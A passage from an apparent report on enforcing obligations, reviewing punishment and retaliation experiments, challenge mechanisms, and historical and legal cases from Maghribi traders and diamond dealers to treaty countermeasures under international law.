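The cities differed little in how severely people punished free riders, so this does not explain the pattern. They differed much more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, which is punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Muscat and Athens. The more a city's participants engaged in it, the less they contributed (rank correlation −0.90). Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five.

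Revenge accounts for some of the antisocial punishment. In the pooled data from all the cities, people who received more punishment in one round punished high contributors more in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but they would naturally suspect high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest, as possible motives, a desire for dominance, resentment of do-gooders and a dislike of anyone who departs from the group's usual behaviour.

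Antisocial punishment was stronger in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. Herrmann and colleagues infer that informal sanctions complement formal law rather than simply substitute for it. This fits Brigham's objection to Ellickson that neighbours who enforce their own norms may be relying on law in the background. The inference is far from secure, because it compares a small number of countries that differ in many other ways. But the experiment shows that giving everybody the power to punish can achieve nothing when people disagree about who deserves punishment.

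Punishment looks less beneficial when judged by earnings than by contributions. According to National Geographic's *Winners don't punish*, the study's supplementary data show lower average earnings with punishment in 13 of the 16 cities. In Boston, where contributions almost doubled, a longer game might well have reversed any early loss. More rounds seem less likely to have helped in Athens, where people paid to punish one another and contributed slightly less than before.

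### When the target can hit back

The standard design protects punishers from reprisal by hiding their identities from the people they punish, and the computer often relabels the players between rounds. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, removed part of this protection by adding a third stage, in which players learned who had punished them and could punish back. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

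An earlier version, Nikiforakis (2004), *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, gives details of sessions with 84 students in London that used nearly the same price list as Fehr and Gächter's. In reshuffled groups, more than half of those who retaliated assigned exactly as many points as they had received, and 13 per cent assigned more. By the last round, contributions averaged 3.1 tokens, compared with 9.3 in a control session without retaliation. The exact size of this gap is unreliable, because each session had only 12 participants and one session included four people who never contributed anything.

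Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, asked whether a longer game would make up for the cost of retaliation. They assigned 120 students in Melbourne to groups of four for 30 rounds, with ten groups in each of three conditions:

- **No punishment.**
- **Standard punishment.** Members had one chance to punish in each round, and the computer gave them new labels before the next.
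- **Rich punishment.** Members kept the same labels throughout, and punishment continued within a round until nobody wanted to add to it or could do so. They could retaliate, defend a friend, or punish somebody who had failed to punish.

The table gives averages per person for the last 15 rounds. Its final column is the difference between what members would have earned from their contributions alone and what they actually earned.

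| | Contribution | Earnings | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | 22.7 | 0 |
| Standard punishment | 14.8 | 27.7 | 1.2 |
| Rich punishment | 12.5 | 24.3 | 3.2 |

Standard punishment succeeded again, as it had in the fifty-round experiment. With rich punishment, members still contributed far more than without punishment, but some of them feuded, and their spending on punishment did not decline over time. Their earnings were not significantly higher than those of groups that could not punish. Ten groups per condition are too few to rule out a modest gain, so this result does not show that feuds cancel the benefit entirely.

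Putterman notes that John Locke raised the same problem in the seventeenth century, warning that offenders often resist and may seriously harm people who try to punish them. His solution was for individuals to hand the state their right to punish. Milder punishment may also help. In an experiment in which earlier rounds affected later ones, the groups that succeeded punished cautiously. Players often answered a heavy punishment in the first round with immediate retaliation, while free riding spread in groups that never punished.

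Experimental evidence published in 2023 suggests that people retaliate when they suspect the punisher of an ulterior motive. This is a problem for counterparty enforcement, because the buyer that keeps its credits after finding the seller in breach always has such a motive. An appointed enforcer with nothing to gain from the penalty should arouse less suspicion, but only if the party it punishes can see that it is neutral.

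### Two parties and a bystander

Each of these groups contains several possible punishers. When two parties enforce each other's obligations, the victim of a breach has to act alone, but it can withhold cooperation from the cheat without harming anyone else. In a public goods game, a member who stops contributing hurts the loyal members as much as the free rider.

Anna Dreber and colleagues studied this case with 104 people in the Boston area. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), two players met repeatedly, and after each round they had a three-quarters chance of playing another. Each chose one of three moves:

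- **Cooperate.** This cost 1 and gave the other player 2 in some sessions and 3 in others.
- **Defect.** This gained 1 and cost the other player 1.
- **Punish.** This cost 1 and took 4 from the other player.

Victims could pay 1 to take 4 from a cheat, but this was a worse bargain than it looks because they could defect instead. Punishing left the victim 2 worse off than defecting did and took only 3 more from the cheat. If cooperation was worth 3 to the recipient, a victim who defected instead of cooperating already left the cheat 4 worse off, with a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 3.

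People cooperated more often when they could punish, but they did not earn more on average, and the highest earners tended to punish the least. *Winners don't punish* reports that costly punishment typically failed to restore cooperation after a defection, and sometimes provoked a counter-punishment that ruined both players. Forgiving the defection or defecting in return sometimes did restore cooperation. According to National Geographic, the top earners also met defectors, and generally defected in response. The correlation between punishing less and earning more does not prove that punishing lowered earnings, because a player with a hostile partner would both punish more and earn less. But it supports the earlier theoretical case for withholding, which the injured party can do without further loss.

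Bayer (2019) compared an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with two versions that included a punishment move. In one, punishing always paid less than some other move. In the other, mutual punishment was a Nash equilibrium, so the threat to punish should have been more credible. The option to punish lowered the players' combined earnings, partly because it led to damaging counter-punishment. Players retaliated whether or not mutual punishment was an equilibrium, which Bayer takes as a sign that they acted more out of emotion than strategy.

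A party that threatens a sanction can also receive less than it would have without the threat. In a trust game published in *Nature* in 2003, an investor could send up to ten money units to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the trustee decided how much to send back. In one condition, the investor could announce a fine for returning less than a stated amount. Trustees returned the least when the investor threatened the fine, and the most when the investor could have threatened it but chose not to. The fine was too small to make full repayment worthwhile for a selfish trustee, so a sanction large enough to deter might have had a different effect.

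If the victim's threat is often counterproductive, a bystander might seem a better enforcer. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher compared punishment by victims and bystanders in 2004. In one game, a participant divided 100 points with a recipient who had none. A bystander with 50 points watched and could spend them to punish the divider, and each point spent took three from the divider. Nearly two-thirds of bystanders punished unequal divisions, and they punished more the less the recipient got. When bystanders watched a Prisoner's Dilemma, up to about 60 per cent of them punished defection.

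In further sessions, Fehr and Fischbacher let victims punish, and victims punished much more severely than bystanders did. The counterparty is therefore the more reliable source of a sanction, at least among people who are angry and have been told the facts. But a harsher punishment also leaves more to avenge. Each bystander was also a stranger acting alone, and several acting together might have matched the victim's deterrent effect.

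A group could therefore simply permit victims to punish offenders, since many will do so without further encouragement, but it would have to pay or oblige bystanders if it depended on their help. These games don't show who should judge, because everyone in them knew exactly what the offender had done, so even a vindictive victim who punished too harshly could not invent an offence.

### What groups choose when they can vote

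In most of these studies, experimenters impose the power to punish. When groups choose their own rules, they tend to limit it. Arhan Ertan, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman (2009) let groups in a public goods game vote on whether members could punish low, average or high contributors. No group ever voted to allow punishment of high contributors, and most eventually allowed punishment of low ones. Groups with that rule had high contributions and high earnings.

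The vote decided only who could legitimately be punished, and left the monitoring and punishing to the members. Hadfield and Weingast's public classification of wrongs would do the same for a group of buyers. Participants in Muscat or Athens were willing to punish high contributors, so they might have voted differently and approved rules that allowed it.

Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran (2014) let groups choose between no sanctions, informal sanctions that members imposed on one another, and a formal scheme that automatically fined anyone who withheld contributions. The formal scheme had a fixed cost, but standard theory predicts that a group will choose it whenever it creates more value than it costs. Groups chose informal sanctions surprisingly often, especially when the formal scheme was expensive, and used them successfully.

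Informal sanctions worked better when the group had voted for them, and so did formal fines too low to deter a selfish person. People may learn from a vote that the others intend to cooperate, or they may feel bound by a rule they helped to choose. Voting might also show the members of an agent marketplace that others intend to cooperate, even if no sense of obligation affected their conduct.

James Andreoni and Laura Gee (2012) let groups hire an enforcer, which they called a "hired gun". It punished only the lowest contributor, and just enough that this person would have done better as the second lowest. Suppose members contribute 20, 20, 15 and 10 in the game with a return of 0.4. The last member saves 3 by contributing 5 tokens less than the next person, so a penalty slightly above 3 is enough. Each member then wants to avoid being last, which raises contributions. In equilibrium, everybody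 complies and the enforcer has almost nothing to punish.

Participants paid for this enforcer more than 70 per cent of the time, and it raised their welfare by 15 to 40 per cent. Most of the gain came from less vengeful punishment between members, who could still punish one another but mostly stopped once the enforcer was dealing with the free rider. This agrees with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's result that when a group has an effective enforcer, only the enforcer should punish ordinary members.

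The hired gun, however, was a fixed rule that could not take bribes, make mistakes or neglect its work, and the same was true of the automatic fines in the voting experiment. Both studies are good evidence for automatic sanctions where breaches are easy to measure, as contributions are in these games. They provide much less evidence about appointing a person or agent with interests of its own, and they do not address Hurwicz's question of who guards the guardians.

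### A challenge mechanism with real buyers and sellers

Retaliation also affects mechanisms that use a counterparty's challenge to reveal the truth. In Moore and Repullo's scheme, a seller can challenge a buyer that understates a dataset's value, and the buyer's response to a test offer then shows whether it lied. Every step relies on the buyer choosing whatever pays it more. Suppose the buyer values the dataset at 14 but reported 10, and the seller has challenged it. The buyer has paid its fine of 9 and must decide whether to buy at 6. The table shows the result of each choice, using the earlier numbers and averaging over the coin toss.

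| | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer accepts the offer | 15 | −1 |
| Buyer refuses the offer | −2 | −2 |

A buyer that resents the challenge can refuse, giving up 1 to reduce the seller's payoff by 17. Subjects in public goods experiments often punish others when giving up 1 takes away only 3, so retaliation here is unsurprising. A seller that does not challenge the lie gets 10. If it challenges and the buyer retaliates with probability *r*, its expected payoff is 15 − 17*r*, so the seller gains by challenging only if *r* is below 5/17, or about 29 per cent.

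Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening (2021) tested mechanisms of this kind and found that the large fines induced retaliation against justified challenges. This problem is separate from the theoretical weakness that Aghion and colleagues identified, which arises when the seller doubts its own information. A seller may fear retaliation even when certain that the buyer lied.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening then added reciprocity to the theory by assuming that people care about repaying kind and unkind treatment. The revised theory explained the behaviour they had observed, and they used it to design a new mechanism that achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. Counterparty challenges can therefore work with people, but the designer has to know how the parties react to a challenge as well as their payoffs. Larger fines can make matters worse, even though they look harmless in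 the original theory because nobody pays them in equilibrium.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

All of this evidence comes from experiments with small stakes and participants who interacted only briefly. Fehr and Gächter's participants earned an average of 34 dollars for about two hours, and Engelmann and Nikiforakis's earned about 44 Australian dollars. Elster (2005) notes that in several such experiments even the experimenter could not tell which participant had made which choice. Anonymity helps rule out concern for reputation as an explanation for punishment, but it also removes a major reason to punish carefully and to keep promises.

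The participants also had unusually good information. In a long experiment with imperfect monitoring, a member who had contributed could appear to the others not to have. Ordinary punishment then raised contributions only modestly and significantly reduced net earnings, yet members kept using it throughout the game. Peer punishment therefore seems to raise net earnings only when monitoring is accurate, as one would expect from the theory of mistaken breaches.

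In 2012, the philosopher Francesco Guala raised a more basic objection. He accepted that people in laboratories will pay to punish, but argued that this doesn't show that such punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. Experimenters give participants a way to punish and few other ways to respond. Anthropologists who describe small societies without a state report mostly gossip, ridicule and ostracism, which require little sacrifice from the individual punisher. Where a society does use harsher sanctions, its members usually coordinate them so that nobody has to bear the burden or the risk of revenge alone.

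Fehr and Gächter's examples from outside the laboratory partly support him. They mention drivers who fought in the American petrol queues of 1979, where one motorist was shot dead for pushing in. That was costly punishment, though not a good model for enforcement. But they also cite an account of British mining communities during the strike of 1984, in which strikers' neighbours expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. The neighbours were mostly withholding their company, which is a different sanction from the one the experiments measure.

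Loukas Balafoutas, Nikos Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach (2014) partially tested Guala's claim in a field experiment among strangers. Actors littered in front of passers-by, who could rebuke them. In some trials, the actor also appeared to need help, which passers-by could refuse as a punishment. Passers-by punished in both ways, so costly punishment does occur in daily life. But they rebuked the actor less often when they could withhold help instead, and other strangers did not reward those who had rebuked an offender.

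An earlier field experiment by Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, cited by Engelmann and Nikiforakis, found that fear of counter-punishment is an important reason people don't confront strangers who violate norms. This supports Guala's view that people choose the easier and safer sanction when they have one. But the offences were trivial and the people involved had no dealings with each other, so these experiments cannot show how a victim with money at stake would respond to a business partner's breach.

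## Field evidence from merchants, neighbours, commons and borrowers

Merchants, ranchers, irrigators and borrowers have had to enforce obligations with their livelihoods at stake. They could respond to a cheat in more ways than a laboratory experiment allows, including gossip, arbitration, lawsuits and taking their business elsewhere. The table shows who usually did each task in six groups. Historians disagree about the Maghribi traders, so that row gives only one side's account.

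| Group | Monitoring | Judging | Sanctioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maghribi traders, 11th century | Merchants and their contacts abroad | Opinion among traders | Other traders, by refusing to hire |
| Champagne fairs, 12th and 13th centuries | The wronged merchant | Princely, town and church courts | Courts and the count's officials |
| New York diamond dealers | The wronged dealer | Fellow dealers as arbitrators | The dealers' club and its members |
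| Shasta County ranchers | The neighbour who suffered the damage | The same neighbour, under shared norms | The same neighbour, helped by gossip |
| Long-lived commons | Users, or guards answerable to them | Users' officials or local tribunals | Users or their officials |
| Joint-liability borrowers | Fellow borrowers and the lender | The lender, from its payment records | Fellow borrowers and the lender |

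### The Maghribi traders and the missing lawsuits

The Maghribis were Jewish traders of North African origin who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might send pepper to an agent in Sicily, who could run off with it or report a lower price than he had received. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, studied the traders' letters from the geniza, a store of old papers in a Fustat synagogue. He argued that the traders formed a "coalition", whose members hired one another as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member.

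A merchant who had lost nothing to a cheat still had a reason not to hire him, because a known cheat needed a higher wage to stay honest. Suppose that an agent can steal 10 in any year but loses his job if he does, and that the discount factor δ is 0.9. Each job also has a one-in-five chance of ending each year for an innocent reason, such as the merchant's bankruptcy. An agent with a clean record expects to find another job at once, so a yearly wage of 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to him, just enough to keep him honest. A known cheat expects nobody else to hire him, so the same wage is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6. The merchant would have to pay him 2.8 a year to keep him honest, and does better to hire an agent with a clean record for 1.

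No trader has to punish merchants who break this boycott, because a cheat already costs more to employ than someone else. But the boycott depends on traders expecting one another to refuse him. If they expected others to hire him, he would cost no more than anyone else, and only his victim would have a reason to refuse him. Greif thinks that merchants in twelfth-century Genoa expected this, and relied more on courts and on sanctions by the victim alone.

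The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They claimed that none of Greif's examples showed a coalition, and that the traders enforced agreements with agents through the legal system. Greif replied case by case in *The Maghribi traders* (2012). One dispute concerned Abun ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, whom other traders suspected of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Edwards and Ogilvie took his letter to mean that someone had accused him in a court of law. Greif answered that the word translated as "court", *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather. In another letter, Abun complained that nobody in the region would go into business with him.

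A second case involved a court more directly. Yaqub, a trader in Fustat, accused his Tunisian agent Yahya of keeping the proceeds of a sale, and people who owed Yahya money began to withhold it. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that the debts belonged to the estate of Yahya's father, and that Yaqub had gone to court. Greif replies that Yahya was liable for his father's affairs, and that Yaqub had appealed to the court several times and failed. Yaqub finally threatened to publicise Yahya's conduct to Jewish communities "in east and west". Yahya's name later appears on a list of people receiving charity.

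Yahya may have been innocent. The leader of the North African Jews reassured him that Yaqub was known for making false accusations. An accuser's reputation therefore gave some protection against invented complaints, though it doesn't seem to have helped Yahya much.

The number of lawsuits is weak evidence for either side. Greif found at most six court records of trade disputes in a collection of 745 documents. Edwards and Ogilvie objected that the synagogue stored papers in Hebrew script, so records from Muslim courts, which used Arabic script, would be missing. Greif replied that many Arabic documents survive, including some about other legal business. But he also warned that the number of cases is a poor measure of a court's importance, because a court that deters cheating will hear few of them, and this weakens his own count as well as his opponents' examples.

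The content of the traders' letters is more telling, since about 15 per cent of it concerns other traders' behaviour. A historian who read thousands of letters from sixteenth-century Genoese merchants found none that told outsiders the details of a deal. The two groups lived centuries apart, so the comparison is rough, but the traders probably wouldn't have written so much about others' conduct if nobody acted on it. Greif also found that 71 per cent of Maghribi traders worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21 per cent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. An agent who was also a merchant had goods and debts of his own in circulation, so others had more to withhold from him.

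Edwards and Ogilvie disagree with Greif less than the tone of their exchange suggests. They accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. Greif accepts that traders used courts for debts and inheritances, and that hearings helped publicise misconduct. Goldberg (2012), in a book on the same merchants, says they used both gossip and legal mechanisms. The letters are reasonable evidence that traders punished people who had not cheated them personally, but poor evidence that such punishment could have supported long-distance trade without any courts.

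### A judge with no power to collect

Gossip reaches fewer of the right people as a trading community grows. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed how a judge who keeps records could replace it. The Law Merchant was the body of commercial custom that medieval merchants supposedly developed for themselves, and the judge in the model has the same name. No two traders in the model ever meet twice, and outsiders cannot see who cheated whom. Each trade has six steps:

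1. Each party may pay the judge a fee to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two parties trade, and either may cheat.
3. A party that made the enquiry may pay a further fee to complain.
4. If the complainant was honest and the other party cheated, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force it to pay.
6. The judge permanently records any judgment that remains unpaid.

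Traders deal honestly when both have made the enquiry and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise each cheats, which amounts to refusing to trade.

In the dataset trade, if δ is 0.9, the enquiry fee is 0.2 and the complaint fee is 0.5, an honest trade brings each party 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A buyer that skips the enquiry saves 0.2 but cannot complain. The seller knows this and will not deal honestly, so the buyer loses a trade worth 2. By enquiring, the buyer protects itself and also helps enforce earlier judgments against the seller, which it would otherwise have little reason to do.

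A victim complains if it expects damages greater than 0.5. The cheat pays if the damages are less than it would lose by being excluded from all future trade, which is 1.8 × 9 = 16.2. To deter cheating, the damages must also exceed the gain of 1, so any award between 1 and 16.2 is effective. A larger award would not deter cheating, because the cheat would refuse to pay, the victim would foresee this and not complain, and the judge would never learn of the breach.

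With these fees, the system works whenever δ is at least 1/2.8, or about 0.36. Two parties that trade with each other every week need a δ of at least 1/3, so strangers with a reliable judge need only slightly more patience to cooperate. Victims also have a reason to report a breach, because they must disclose it to collect damages. In Ali and Miller's model, by contrast, a victim may gain by hiding a breach from its other partners.

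Milgrom and colleagues found that the system can work under much less favourable conditions. In one of their examples, cheating is seven times as profitable as an honest trade, a complaint costs three times that honest profit, and half of any assets paid in damages are lost in the transfer. A δ of 0.9 is still enough to keep traders honest. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so traders pay only the enquiry fees.

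The judge could demand bribes from honest traders by threatening to record false judgments against them. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can withstand some such threats, because a judge's business depends on a reputation for honesty. They do not claim to cover every form of corruption.

### What happened at the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues based their model partly on the fairs of Champagne, a county in what is now north-eastern France. Six fairs a year, each lasting about six weeks, made the county the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, dispute the claim that merchants there enforced contracts without the state. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and, from the 1170s, appointed special fair-wardens. Merchants could register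 contracts with the wardens and complain to them about unpaid debts. By the 1260s, the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people.

Merchants could also choose among public courts. In 1278, a Florentine merchant declared before the mayor's court in Provins that he and his associates had been paid a debt. A priory had jurisdiction during the first week of one fair, and its court was so busy that it usually sat until midnight on the last day. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that competition between the courts encouraged impartial judgments. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, goes further and calls the story of a separate medieval merchant law a myth.

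The objection weakens the fairs as a precedent for private enforcement more than it weakens the model. Milgrom and colleagues allow that the judge might be a local official and a local lord might appoint honest judges and tax the transactions they registered. Their point is that a judge has no power to seize goods beyond the border.

The counts dealt with that problem by withholding access to the fairs. In 1242–43, men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants who were travelling to the fairs. The count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims received compensation. He also used exclusion to secure loans. When the countess of Flanders and Hainaut borrowed a large sum at the fairs in 1221, the terms required him to ban merchants from her lands if she failed to repay. This sanction at a distance resembled the one in the model, except that a prince imposed it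 and it punished people who had done nothing wrong.

The counts had good reason to keep justice impartial because the fairs brought them a large income. But after the French crown had taken over the county, the tax yield of five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 two or three years later. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute both the rise and the decline of the fairs to the policies of the public authorities. An appointed enforcer is easier to trust while it earns more from honest trade than from favouring one side.

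### Diamond dealers who opt out of court

The New York diamond trade, which the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described in her 1992 article *Opting Out of the Legal System*, is a better-documented example of private judges. Dealers pass valuable stones to one another on credit, often sealing the deal with only a handshake and a traditional Yiddish blessing. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club agree to take disputes over these deals to the club instead of suing. The club first tries to get the two sides to settle. If that fails, arbitrators whom the members elect from among themselves decide the case.

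The arbitrators keep a ruling secret as long as the loser pays. If he does not, the club displays his name and informs diamond exchanges in other countries. It can also suspend or expel him. This closely resembles the last two steps of the Law Merchant model. A dealer who pays keeps his reputation, so he has a reason to accept even a ruling he thinks is wrong. Expulsion was especially serious when Bernstein studied the trade, because many dealers belonged to close Orthodox Jewish communities and did business with relatives and family friends.

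These dealers could have used the courts but chose not to. Bernstein explains that arbitration was quicker and more private, and that the arbitrators knew the trade. They could estimate how much a late payment had cost a dealer, which would be hard for a court. But New York courts will generally enforce the club's arbitration awards. The diamond trade is therefore stronger evidence for expert private judging than for doing without the state.

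In both the club and the model, the counterparty notices the breach and complains, but it doesn't decide its own case. Its refusal to trade again is only a small part of the sanction.

### Cattle and neighbours in Shasta County

The ranchers of Shasta County gave the counterparty a much larger role. When Ellickson interviewed residents in the 1980s, the law divided the county into "open range", where owners were generally not liable for damage by cattle that strayed on to unfenced land, and "closed range", where they were. He found that this difference hardly affected how neighbours settled disputes, though he had expected it to. Residents in both areas believed that an owner should control his cattle and make up for any harm they did.

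Neighbours kept rough mental accounts of what they owed one another. A rancher who found a neighbour's cow in his pasture would telephone the owner and perhaps feed the animal for a few days. He seldom asked for money. He might already owe the neighbour for help with a fence, or expect a favour later, and most people thought cash was an unfriendly way to settle up. An owner whose cattle strayed often was supposed to restore the balance by doing something useful for the neighbour.

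If he did not, his neighbours first reminded him of the problem and then complained about him to others, which was usually enough because residents cared about their reputations. If gossip failed, a victim might threaten action against the animals, and in a few cases people drove cattle far away or injured or killed them. Some of this self-help was illegal, but residents thought it fair after repeated warnings. Claims for damages were rare, and residents disapproved of neighbours who hired lawyers over a stray cow.

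Misunderstandings can trap tit-for-tat players in a cycle of retaliation. Ranchers who keep a running account do not expect every incident to balance, so a dispute over one cow does not start a feud. Starting with a mild sanction also gives the cow's owner time to explain or apologise. The victim judges his own case, but gossip works only if he persuades other neighbours, and an unreasonable complaint would harm his standing.

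The method worked less well on people who did not depend on their neighbours' goodwill. One large rancher ignored years of complaints about his cattle, and his opponents eventually asked the county government to change the legal status of the range. When a motorist hit a cow on the highway, the parties were often strangers facing an expensive loss, with an insurance company involved, and they were more willing to use the law. Counterparty enforcement worked here for small harms between people who expected to remain neighbours, and county officials and courts were available for the rest.

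### Guards and fines on the commons

A stray cow has one obvious victim. When a farmer takes too much water from a shared canal, he harms everyone downstream, and each victim may leave the enforcement to someone else. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared groups that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries. She identified eight design principles that the lasting institutions had in common. Two of them concern monitoring and sanctions directly:

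- **Accountable monitors.** The people who check the resource and its users' conduct are users themselves or answer to the users.
- **Graduated sanctions.** Users who break the rules are likely to receive penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Other users, or officials who answer to them, impose the penalties.

Another principle is that users can resolve conflicts locally, quickly and cheaply. The rest include clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, and a say for users in changing those rules.

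Some of these groups made monitoring almost effortless. On irrigation canals where farmers take turns, the next farmer waits at his gate for the water to come on time and the current one wants his full turn, so each has a reason to watch the other. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for putting too many cows on the common pasture could keep half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations. His obligation to the villagers gave them some control over how he did it.

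The farmer waiting for water is a counterparty and an excellent monitor, but he doesn't usually decide the penalty. Irrigators around Valencia in Spain elect the officials of a water court, which has long heard disputes in public outside the city's cathedral. As with the diamond dealers, the people affected bring the complaint, and someone else who knows the business decides it.

Ostrom found that a first fine was often far smaller than the gain from stealing water in a dry season. Her explanation is that most users are willing to comply as long as most others do. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and assures others that the monitors are working. It also does limited harm if the offender made an honest mistake or faced an emergency. Repeat offenders can face heavier penalties, and the prospect of losing access altogether may matter more than the fine.

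In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás tested the principles against a larger body of 91 studies and concluded that the evidence supported them well. They also split three of the eight principles in two. One split separates monitoring users from monitoring the resource, because a group may know how much each member takes without knowing whether the fish are running out.

This evidence is broad, but it doesn't establish cause. A community whose members trust one another may find it easier both to appoint honest monitors and to preserve its forest. If so, introducing monitors without that trust would achieve less than the correlation suggests. The principles also tend to occur together, so these cases can't show how well graduated sanctions would work in a group without clear boundaries or cheap dispute resolution.

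### Making borrowers answer for one another

Lenders to poor households have tried to create peer enforcement. Under joint liability, which the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh made famous, members of a small group borrow separately, but each is responsible if another fails to repay. The lender may demand the missing money from the others or refuse the whole group further loans.

Economists expected joint liability to improve repayment for three reasons. Neighbours know who is reliable, so they can keep risky borrowers out of the group. They can see whether a member spends the loan on a market stall or a wedding. They can also put pressure on a member who can repay but refuses to, when the lender has no collateral to seize. In this report's terms, joint liability turns peers into counterparties, because they now lose something when another borrower defaults.

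Medieval rulers may have used a similar device. Greif argues that if a merchant defaulted abroad and his home court did nothing, the victim's court would seize property from other merchants of the defaulter's town, which gave the town a reason to discipline its own members. Edwards and Ogilvie reject his claim that the Champagne fairs were a prime example of this system, although the count's threat against Piacenza put similar pressure on a community.

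The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate pointed out in 1995 that joint liability can also increase default. Suppose two borrowers each owe 12, and access to future loans is worth 15 to each. A borrower liable only for her own debt will pay 12 to keep that access. If she is liable for both debts and her partner's business fails, she would have to pay 24 to keep it, so she defaults too. Joint liability helps when fear of her neighbours' anger makes an unwilling partner pay, but it does harm when the partner is unable to pay.

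Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan tested the overall effect of joint liability in two randomised trials with a bank in the Philippines, reported in 2014. In one trial, the bank removed joint liability from a random half of 169 existing lending centres, each with about 20 women. After three years, the converted centres had no higher default than the others and had grown larger. However, the existing borrowers had joined under joint liability, so their neighbours might already have screened out people likely to default.

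The other trial dealt with that problem by assigning villages at random to joint or individual liability when the bank first entered them. Default again did not differ after two years, but the bank created fewer groups in the villages with individual liability. Its loan officers may have been less willing to lend without joint liability.

These trials are the strongest causal evidence in this area, and they count against the assumption that peers must share a loss before people will keep their promises. Peers may still have mattered, because borrowers in both kinds of centre met every week and a missed payment could be embarrassing. The bank could also refuse new loans to anyone who defaulted, which is ordinary counterparty withholding. A study of an Indian lender that moved from individual to joint liability found that the same borrowers became somewhat less likely to miss payments. Joint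 liability therefore seems to matter in some places, while in the Philippines the meetings and the threat of losing future loans were enough.

### Survivors and insiders

Apart from the lending trials, most of these precedents come from institutions that lasted long enough to leave records or attract a researcher. Suppose 100 villages let farmers fine one another, feuds destroy the arrangement in 80, and a historian later studies the other 20. The historian would see only successes and might recommend mutual fines to everyone. Ostrom reduced this problem by including failed and fragile cases, such as Turkish fisheries where users never agreed on rules. Nobody has a comparable list of merchant coalitions that collapsed early and left few letters.

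The systems that survived also had unusual members. Maghribi traders could recognise one another by name, family and birthplace. Diamond dealers had to be admitted to a club, and ranchers could not easily sell their land over a dispute with a neighbour. Because they expected to stay, members had a reason to care about their reputations.

Greif reports that the Maghribis regarded trade with the Christian world as highly profitable but did not employ Italian Jewish traders as agents. An outsider had less to gain from a good reputation among the Maghribis, so he would have been more expensive to keep honest. By Greif's count, Muslims made up less than 2 per cent of the Maghribis' known agents and partners. A group that enforces obligations by exclusion may therefore miss profitable trade with honest outsiders.

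The Law Merchant model gives a rough idea of how closed a group has to be. Suppose a seller with a judgment against it can abandon its name and register a new one. It will pay the damages only if they are less than the cost of the new identity, including the time needed to regain other traders' trust. In the dataset trade, damages have to exceed 1 to deter cheating, so if a new identity costs less than 1, no award can both deter the seller and persuade it to pay.

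## States enforcing treaties against each other

A state cannot escape its debts by registering a new name, as a seller may be able to. The 193 members of the United Nations know one another and expect to keep dealing with one another indefinitely. No higher authority can reliably make them meet their obligations. International courts can usually hear a case only if both states accept their jurisdiction, and they have no police to carry out a judgment. Much of the enforcement therefore falls to the state that suffers the breach, and international law sets limits on how that state may respond.

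### Suspending the treaty

The basic rule is in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, publishes in its treaty series. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose, so a report that arrives a week late would not normally count. When a treaty has more than two parties, the convention allows three responses:

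- All the other parties may agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or for everyone.
- A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, because one state that secretly rearms endangers all the others.

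A state that wants to use Article 60 must first give written notice of what it intends to do and why. Except in urgent cases, it must then wait at least three months. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement.

### Countermeasures

Suspension sets the treaty obligation aside. A countermeasure leaves the obligation in force but excuses the injured state for temporarily not performing it. The two obligations need not be related, so a state might answer an unpaid debt by withholding landing rights it had promised to the debtor's airline. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Articles 49 to 54 of its Articles on State Responsibility. These are not a treaty. Tams (2002) records that the General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments, though courts often rely on them. The main conditions are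 these:

1. **Breach.** The target must actually have broken an obligation that it owed to the injured state.
2. **Demand.** The injured state must first call on the violator to stop the breach and repair the harm.
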